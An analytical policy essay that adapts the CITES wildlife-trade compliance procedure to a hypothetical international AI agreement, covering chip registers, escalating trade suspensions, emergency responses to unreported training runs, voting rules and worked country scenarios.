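The idea of tying AI trade to compliance with shared rules predates most of these controls. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an international organisation that would certify countries, rather than individual companies, for overseeing AI to an agreed standard. Members could ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to export chips and other inputs to those countries.

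Like most CITES suspensions, the import ban would restrict a country's exports, so it could put pressure on a country that makes its own chips. It would be much harder to apply in 2026 than when Trager and colleagues proposed it, because companies now use AI at so many stages of their work. Customs officers can recognise a giant clam by looking at it, but inspecting a pump wouldn't tell them whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design it.

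*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) focuses on chips. Under its proposed "Secure Chips Agreement", an International Artificial Intelligence Agency would conduct inspections and monitoring, and members would promise not to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state the agency had not found compliant. Countries outside the agreement would lose access to those chips, which gives them a reason to join.

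Under both plans, a country must qualify before it gets full access. Under CITES, a party can generally trade until the committee recommends otherwise, so a country that is breaking the rules benefits from delay. A certification system would remove that benefit, because a country that stalls the inspectors gets no chips in the meantime. It would also limit stockpiling, at least by countries that had never qualified. However, a poor country with honest intentions and few officials might wait years for its certificate, much as Niger and the Solomon Islands have waited for their suspensions to end.

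The 2025 draft treaty on superintelligence goes further than a trade suspension because it would also restrict the chips a country already has. Only members could own or operate chips, or chip factories, that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Some AI work would be allowed under international supervision, but only members could do it. Members would also have to assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" to prevent non-members from developing superintelligence. CITES can recommend suspending trade with a non-member, but it has never claimed authority over what a non-member may own.

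No published AI proposal appears to use CITES as a model. Trager and colleagues drew on the bodies that oversee civil aviation, shipping and money laundering, while both proposals from 2025 draw on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty is a natural model if the main goal is to keep a dangerous technology from spreading, but its enforcement can be blocked. When the nuclear inspectorate's board finds a country in noncompliance, it reports the case to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto sanctions. The CITES committee can recommend a suspension by a simple majority, and no party has a veto.

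## What would a similar procedure for AI look like?

An AI agreement could borrow from CITES a committee that acts by majority vote and a series of milder steps that give a government several chances to correct itself before trade stops. The AI procedure would need to move much faster than CITES does. The design below is an illustration, and its thresholds, deadlines and voting rules are invented except where they come from a named proposal.

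*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides an AI agreement into rules, an institution that enforces them, and technical means of checking compliance, such as chip tracking and inspections. It studies only the technical means and leaves aside legal and political obstacles. A CITES-style procedure would be part of the institution, but it could work only if outsiders could check whether a country had kept the rules.

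### Four duties

The simplest grounds for a CITES suspension are failures that are easy to verify, such as not passing a required law or not submitting a required report. A similar procedure for AI would start with duties that are similarly easy to check.

| Duty | CITES counterpart | What counts as a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Require a licence for any site with computing power equal to more than 1,000 H100 chips | National Legislation Project | No adequate law one year after joining |
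| Update a register of the chips at these sites every 90 days, and report any training run above 10²⁵ operations before it starts | Annual reports | A missing or false entry |
| Enforce the licensing law | Article XIII procedure | The government knows of an unlicensed site or run and does not act |
| Admit inspectors | None, because CITES needs an invitation | Refusal, or delay beyond the deadline |

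The 90-day updates come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the 2025 draft treaty. The treaty would monitor any cluster of more than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) and ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The illustration sets much higher limits because it is meant to license large projects, not to halt progress in AI.

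The two limits have to fit together. If chips work at half their rated speed on 8-bit arithmetic, as the draft treaty assumes, a site with 1,000 H100s needs about 117 days to complete 10²⁵ operations. An unregistered site could therefore break the training limit, but only by running for months. The Anthropic and Amazon site at New Carlisle, which has computing power equal to roughly 700,000 H100s according to Epoch AI, could do the same work in about four hours.

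The limits would also become less effective over time. The draft treaty cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. After two years, a training run of about 10²⁴ operations might produce what 10²⁵ does now. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research. If an agreement left research unrestricted, its members would have to keep lowering the limits, and would eventually have to either regulate ordinary businesses or accept that the agreement had only delayed AI progress.

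A government could also pass the law, file the reports and still let a dangerous project go ahead, much as some countries filed ivory plans and changed little else. The best protection is a second source for every report. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, ranks customs and financial records as the most feasible way to check compliance, ahead of remote sensing, inspections and checks built into the hardware. If a supplier's records show 20,000 chips delivered and the buyer's register lists 12,000, the Secretariat can ask what happened to the other 8,000.

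### From an inquiry to a full suspension

The table gives the ordinary procedure. "Day" is the earliest day on which a step can begin.

| Step | Day | Trigger | Who decides | Measure and deadline | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | 0 | Records that do not match, or a complaint from a member | Secretariat | Written questions, 10 days to answer | The answer explains the facts |
| Caution | 10 | No adequate answer | Secretariat | A letter that names the article at issue and offers help, 15 days to respond | The country corrects the fault |
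| Public notice | 25 | The fault remains | Secretariat | A notice to all members and suppliers, 15 days to respond | A second notice reports the correction |
| Action plan | 40 | The fault remains | Committee | 20 days to submit a plan with dated steps | Inspectors confirm the last step |
| Purchase cap | 60 | No adequate plan, or a missed date | Committee | New chips only to replace worn-out ones, reviewed after 30 days | The country has an adequate plan and has completed its first step |
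| Partial suspension | 90 | No progress under the cap | Committee and supplier states | No new AI chips, and no rented computing power abroad for large training runs, reviewed after 90 days | Inspectors confirm the main steps |
| Full suspension | 180 | Continued refusal | Committee and supplier states | No AI chips, parts, software updates or AI services, apart from exemptions | Inspectors confirm compliance |

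The 10 days allowed for an inquiry match the longest reply time under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The draft treaty would allow only five and require an acknowledgement within 36 hours. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) supports something like the public notice. It argues that states currently face too few consequences for violations, and proposes continuous reviews that would link violations to a country's international reputation.

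A government that has to get a law through parliament can take longer than six months. Within 60 days it has to produce only a plan, which can allow a year or more for the law. As long as the country meets the plan's dates, it stays at the action-plan step and trade continues. Mexico wrote an acceptable plan within weeks once it had a reason to.

The CITES Standing Committee meets too rarely to keep to such a timetable. The AI agreement would need a separate compliance committee, as Scanlon proposes for CITES, with members who could meet online every two weeks.

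### Missing reports

Late registers need a separate procedure from false ones, because lateness does not show that a government is hiding anything. The procedure should be simple and should not depend on anyone's motives. If a country misses an update, it gets a reminder and 30 days to file. If it still has not filed, the purchase cap starts automatically. The partial suspension starts automatically after two missed updates in a row. Both end on the day the Secretariat receives the missing registers and finds them complete. A country that has only failed to file never faces a full suspension.

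A chip stock that doubles every year would grow eightfold if the agreement waited three years, as CITES does. The AI procedure could also apply after any three missed updates within two years, consecutive or not, to catch countries that file only occasionally.

Automatic penalties would be harsh after a disaster such as the hurricane in Dominica. The committee could extend a deadline once, for up to 90 days, if the country asked before the deadline passed. A country could abuse this, but it would gain little from one extension, and suppliers would still report what they delivered.

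### A dangerous training run

None of these deadlines would help against a dangerous training run already under way. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5×10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4. On the same assumptions, New Carlisle could perform that many in just over eight days, before the deadline for answering an ordinary inquiry.

The emergency route would apply if the Secretariat had credible evidence of an unreported run above the limit, or if inspectors found alarming behaviour in a model during a reported run.

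- **Hour 0:** The director of the Secretariat alerts the government, asks it to pause the run, and informs the countries that supply its chips and cloud services.
- **Hour 12:** The government says whether the run exists and who is responsible for it.
- **Hour 24:** Inspectors have access to the site and its logs. If they do not, suppliers hold back chip deliveries and cloud companies stop renting computing power to the country.
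- **Hour 72:** The committee confirms, changes or ends these measures.
- **Day 30:** The measures end unless the committee renews them.

The 24-hour limit comes from the draft treaty, which would also let officials watch the site in the meantime and search vehicles that leave it. However, every member of the treaty's Executive Council must consent to an inspection, and the council would initially consist of the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. In the illustration, the director can order the inspection, and the committee can overrule the director afterwards.

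The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Either government could use the channel to deliver the first alert to the other, but it would not oblige either of them to stop anything.

False alarms would be expensive. New Carlisle cost about $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. Spread over five years, that is roughly $58 million for three idle days. The true loss would probably be smaller, because the company could save the half-trained model, use the chips for permitted work and resume later. A government that believed the run was dangerous would consider this a small cost, but a committee that caused several such pauses over false alarms would soon lose its members' support. That is a good reason to require a vote within 72 hours and publish the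 evidence afterwards.

A more serious weakness is that trade measures can stop a run at once only if it uses rented computers abroad. The draft treaty therefore authorises "Protective Actions", which could include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes, normally after sanctions and other measures have failed. The illustration leaves these out because a government would be much less willing to show inspectors its data centres if the same committee could approve an attack on them. Without them, the emergency route relies on the government's cooperation in the cases where cooperation is least likely.

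### How much computing power a suspension removes

Suppose a country's chip stock would double every year with open trade, but shrink by 10% a year without it as chips fail. After *t* years of suspension, the country would have 0.9ᵗ/2ᵗ, or 0.45ᵗ, of the stock it would otherwise have had. That is about 88% after 60 days, 45% after one year and 20% after two.

Most of the loss comes from missed growth, so the result depends mainly on how fast the stock would have grown. The table compares the assumed doubling with two estimates from Epoch AI. Epoch AI found that total computing power had grown by about 2.3 times a year since 2019 for Nvidia's chips, and by about 3.3 times a year since 2022 for all major chip designers together.

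| Yearly growth with trade | Share left after 60 days | Share left after one year | Growth over six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times (the example) | 88% | 45% | 64-fold |
| 2.3 times | 86% | 39% | 148-fold |
| 3.3 times | 81% | 27% | About 1,300-fold |

Doubling is therefore a cautious assumption, at least for the world as a whole. A single country may grow faster or slower, and the highest rate is unlikely to last six years. Epoch AI reports that the computing power added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, but has grown by a factor of only about 2.5 a year since 2024.

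The 10% loss is a guess, but it matters less. After a year, the country would have 50% of its expected stock if no chips failed, 45% if 10% failed, and 40% if 20% failed.

A slow procedure would undo much of the effect. Laos was in CITES proceedings for about six years before the committee suspended all its commercial trade. In six years, the example country's chip stock would grow 64-fold. A suspension would still cut the stock to 45% of its expected size within a year, but the country would then have almost 58 times as many chips as when the inquiry began. At a loss of 10% a year, it would take nearly 40 years to return to its original stock. If the agreement is meant to limit a country's absolute capabilities, a suspension this late is close to useless.

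### Stockpiling and the purchase cap

Suppose the country starts with 100,000 chips and can stockpile during a year of warnings before trade is suspended. If trade stayed open instead, it would have 400,000 chips after two years.

| What the country does during the year of warnings | Chips when the suspension starts | Chips a year later | Share of the 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys at its normal rate | 200,000 | 180,000 | 45% |
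| Buys two years' worth at once | 400,000 | 360,000 | 90% |
| Can only replace worn-out chips | 100,000 | 90,000 | 23% |

By buying early, the country would avoid almost all the effect of the first year's suspension. Orders this large are plausible. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* reports that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million of Nvidia's H200 chips. An H200 has about the same rated speed as an H100, so the full order would have roughly tripled the computing power that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025.

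The cap prevents this by allowing only replacements. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes similar quotas or ceilings on how many chips a buyer can legally purchase. These limits would apply to individual buyers through their export licences, so the illustration extends the idea to a whole country.

In the ordinary procedure, the cap cannot start until day 60, which would leave seven weeks for panic buying after the caution. To cover this period, the agreement could automatically limit suppliers' chip deliveries, from the day of the caution, to their average rate over the previous year. This limit could be enforced if the agreement also adopted the draft treaty's rule that members must give 14 days' notice of any transfer of AI chips and wait for approval.

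With the speed limit and the cap, the example country would have about three-quarters of its expected stock on day 180, when a full suspension could begin. After another year it would have about a third of its expected stock, or slightly fewer chips than it started with.

The country could fairly complain that it was being punished before anyone had established a breach. But the speed limit only holds its purchases to the previous year's level, and the cap leaves every existing data centre running. Suppliers could also keep the country's orders in the queue, so that it would not lose its place if it cleared its name.

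A government that planned to break the agreement could still stockpile before anyone suspected it. The Secretariat could treat a sudden jump in orders as grounds for an inquiry, although some jumps would turn out to reflect an ordinary building boom.

### Authority and votes

The parties to CITES never settled whether the treaty authorises suspensions. The AI agreement should authorise them explicitly. One article should state that members "shall" stop the listed trade when the committee decides on a suspension. Another should state that each member accepts that others may stop this trade with it, which would be useful in any dispute at the World Trade Organization. Each member would have to pass the necessary export law before joining.

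Governments may refuse to sign such a treaty. CITES may have so many members partly because its committee only recommends trade suspensions. A binding power would be easier to accept if it covered a short list of goods and breaches and the committee could not extend either list. Even then, a country could ignore the treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a system in which chip exports to listed countries would need a licence from an international authority. It warns that such agreements seem hard to protect against a member that later decides to break them. A clear duty would not remove this danger, but a member that refused to comply would be in breach of the treaty.

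It is harder to settle who should vote. The accused country should be able to speak but not vote, since few governments would vote to suspend their own trade. The countries that supply the chips also have a conflict of interest, because they would lose sales, but they should still vote because they have to carry out the decision. If the United States opposed a suspension and had no vote on it, American companies would probably keep selling.

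In this illustration, a suspension therefore requires a majority of the whole committee and a majority of the supplier states. Supplier states are the countries whose companies design or make AI chips, their memory or the machines that produce them. The accused country is excluded from both counts. If there are five supplier states and one is accused, three of the other four must agree, so no single supplier has a formal veto.

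The draft superintelligence treaty gives the United States and China a veto. Its drafters think no agreement is viable without both, so they would probably call a two-majority rule unrealistic. They may be right, but a veto would let either country block any measure against itself or its customers. Requiring two majorities would at least make it possible to rule against either country.

### Checking the suppliers

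Because few companies make advanced chips, the Secretariat could monitor suspensions much more closely than CITES does. Sellers and buyers would each report every large delivery, and a computer would compare the two sets of records.

Sales records show only where a chip went first. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls assume officials can check who uses a chip after its sale, detect diversion through other countries, and stop a restricted buyer from renting equivalent computing power. The controls provide none of these abilities. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports an allegation that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC. If that is true, TSMC, the industry's most important manufacturer, did not know who its customer was.

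The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require location checks on exported AI chips, for example through periodic contact with a server. Exporters would also have to report evidence of diversion or tampering. Buyers may suspect that a chip that reports its location has other functions that serve its maker. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, replies that the checks need no kill switch, backdoor or change to the hardware. A foreign government would probably want its own engineers to confirm this.

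The same group cites an estimate that smugglers diverted 140,000 advanced chips to China in 2024, somewhat above the figure Epoch AI cites. Suppose a suspended country had a million chips, received another 140,000 through smuggling each year and lost 100,000 to wear. Its stock would grow slightly, but it would still fall far behind a country that doubled its stock. After a year, it would have 52% of the chips it would have had if it had doubled its stock too. Smuggling on this scale would therefore undermine the goal of reducing a country's computing power much more than the goal of keeping it behind.

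### Countries outside the agreement

CITES lets its parties trade with non-members that issue comparable documents. For exports, CITES's *Trade with States not party to the Convention* requires these documents to certify, among other things, that the specimens were obtained legally. The AI agreement could likewise let non-members buy chips if they kept the same register and admitted the same inspectors as members. Other non-members could buy only enough chips for sites below the licensing limit.

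This is more generous than the draft treaty's rules for non-members. It also offers a place for Taiwan, which probably could not join. Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the draft treaty suggests something similar for AI.

If non-members can get chips on the same terms, they may see no reason to join. Members would have a vote, access to help and a right to a hearing, which may persuade some countries. For the rest, accepting inspectors matters more than signing. Denying chips to all non-members would lead more countries to sign, but it would also cut off countries that had done nothing wrong and give them a reason to buy from any supplier outside the agreement.

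### Medical and safety uses

A full suspension could cut hospitals off from the foreign AI models they use and stop researchers from testing whether a model is dangerous. The draft treaty would allow special permission for medical technology, safety evaluations and self-driving vehicles, subject to a veto by the United States or China.

In the illustration, these users would keep access to models running on computers abroad, but the country could not import chips for them. A chip bought for a hospital could be moved elsewhere, whereas a cloud company can see how much computing power a hospital uses and stop the service if the hospital starts training a large model. Drug research would cause disputes because it can require a lot of computing power. The Secretariat could set a monthly limit for each user and publish the list of users.

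Hospitals that relied on foreign computers would have to send patient data abroad, which some countries' laws forbid. Those countries might need a small exemption for chips under international seal. This exemption would be the easiest part of the system to abuse, so inspectors would have to visit the exempt sites more often than their size alone would justify.

### Countries that need help

Many long CITES suspensions applied to governments that lacked staff and money. CITES has begun to respond with its Compliance Assistance Programme, and CoP20 adopted further decisions on the programme, according to InforMEA. The AI agreement should have a similar programme from the start. It could supply a model licensing law, software for the register and engineers on loan. The think tank IFP recommends that countries with national AI institutes jointly develop their capacity for verification, and these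 institutes could provide some of the programme's staff.

Funding would be easy to find if suppliers agreed to a small levy. At the 2026 rate of sales, a 0.01% levy on Nvidia's data-centre revenue would raise roughly $36 million a year, more than five times the CITES budget.

A country that asked for help would get up to six more months before the purchase cap could start. Some governments would ask only to gain time, but they could not use the delay to stockpile because the speed limit on deliveries would still apply. The extra time would end if a country missed a deadline in its plan or turned inspectors away.

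### When a suspension ends

Some CITES suspensions have lasted for decades, partly because nobody had to decide to continue them. In the illustration, the committee reviews each suspension every 90 days, and the suspension ends after a year unless the committee votes to renew it and publishes its reasons.

Automatic expiry would help a stubborn country with powerful friends. The country could do nothing for a year and then persuade one or two supplier states to oppose renewal, much as other governments helped India at Samarkand. To prevent this, a suspension should not expire while the country refuses to admit inspectors. A country that wanted to wait out its suspension would then have to let them in, and the committee would have their report when it voted on renewal.

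### A small importer

Suppose a developing country has computing power equal to 2,000 H100s, all in one government data centre. A year after joining the agreement, it has no licensing law. Its only expert has left for a private company, and nobody answers the Secretariat's questions.

After the caution on day 10, the minister asks for help. The Secretariat sends a model law and two engineers, and the government submits a plan to pass the law within a year. The country continues to buy chips at the previous year's rate. If it meets the plan's deadlines, the purchase cap never takes effect. If the minister ignores the letters, the cap can start on day 60 and a partial suspension on day 90.

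The procedure would work well here, but it might lead to suspension too easily. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's total above 15 million H100 equivalents, of which this country has about one in 7,500. Suppliers would lose almost nothing if sales to it were suspended, so the committee might suspend it readily, as the CITES committee has done with minor wildlife exporters. Yet the country poses little danger, because even with all its chips it would need about eight years to perform as many operations as xAI used for Grok 4. The committee should have to take this into account, and could reserve full suspension for countries with enough chips to complete such a run within a year, which would take about 16,000 H100s. A larger country might then hide its chips in several small ones, but the supplier records would show unusual deliveries to countries with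 few data centres.

### A major chip supplier

Now suppose the accused country's companies design most of the world's AI chips. One of these companies starts an unreported training run above the limit. The government admits the run exists but refuses to let inspectors in, citing national security.

The emergency route fails at hour 24 because the company owns its chips and rents nothing abroad. Other members could withhold memory, chipmaking machines or finished chips from foreign factories. But much of that production ends up in chips that the accused country's companies sell to the rest of the world, so members would cut off their own supply. They could also refuse new contracts for the country's AI services, but this would do considerable harm to businesses that already depend on them. The accused country could retaliate by withholding chips.

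The other supplier states would probably not vote for a suspension. The likely result is a public notice and a demand for an action plan, similar to the finding of noncompliance against the European Union and the United Kingdom in the CITES captive-breeding cases. The agreement could add a penalty that places no burden on the other members, such as taking away the country's vote on all compliance cases until it admits inspectors.

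Smaller members might object to a procedure that can suspend them but not the country with the most powerful computers. No voting rule can create leverage that they do not have. The agreement would still give them a formal finding, based on evidence they could not have gathered alone, which each could use to justify its own measures. Whether that is worth the risk of being suspended would depend on how much they wanted the chips and the help.

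### A country with its own chip industry

The last country starts with the equivalent of one million H100s, and its own factories add 500,000 a year. With trade, its stock would double every year. After one year of suspension it has 1.4 million, or 70% of what it would have had. After two years it has 1.76 million, or 44%. The suspension considerably slows the growth of the country's computing power but doesn't stop it.

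To put more pressure on a suspended country, members would have to withhold the machines, parts and design software that its chip factories need. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* includes loss of access to design tools among its sanctions. China's shortage of advanced chips suggests that the supply of equipment still matters a great deal, but it will matter less each year if China learns to make its own equipment.

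*Protecting American AI Dominance from China’s Globalization Playbook*, an advocacy paper from American Compass, proposes banning all sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety without loosening export controls. Either policy would leave China with little chip supply to lose if it broke an agreement, so China would need its own reasons to comply, such as fear of accidents.

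*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be prepared to threaten to restrict trade to get both countries to slow down. AI Frontiers suggests allowing some chip sales but tying the quality of exported chips to what China can already make. The United States would then aim for a fixed lead instead of the largest possible one.

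Opening trade in order to have something to suspend risks leaving the country with more computing power if the agreement fails. In the example, the country ends up with 2.3 million H100 equivalents if members sell it chips freely for one year and then suspend trade for a year, about 30% more than the 1.76 million it has if they never sell it any. In return, members gain leverage that might keep the agreement from failing. A purchase cap from the first day of the agreement would reduce both the risk and the leverage. Governments that think a single violation could be catastrophic will probably refuse this tradeoff, while those that expect to deal with many smaller violations over the years have more reason to accept it.
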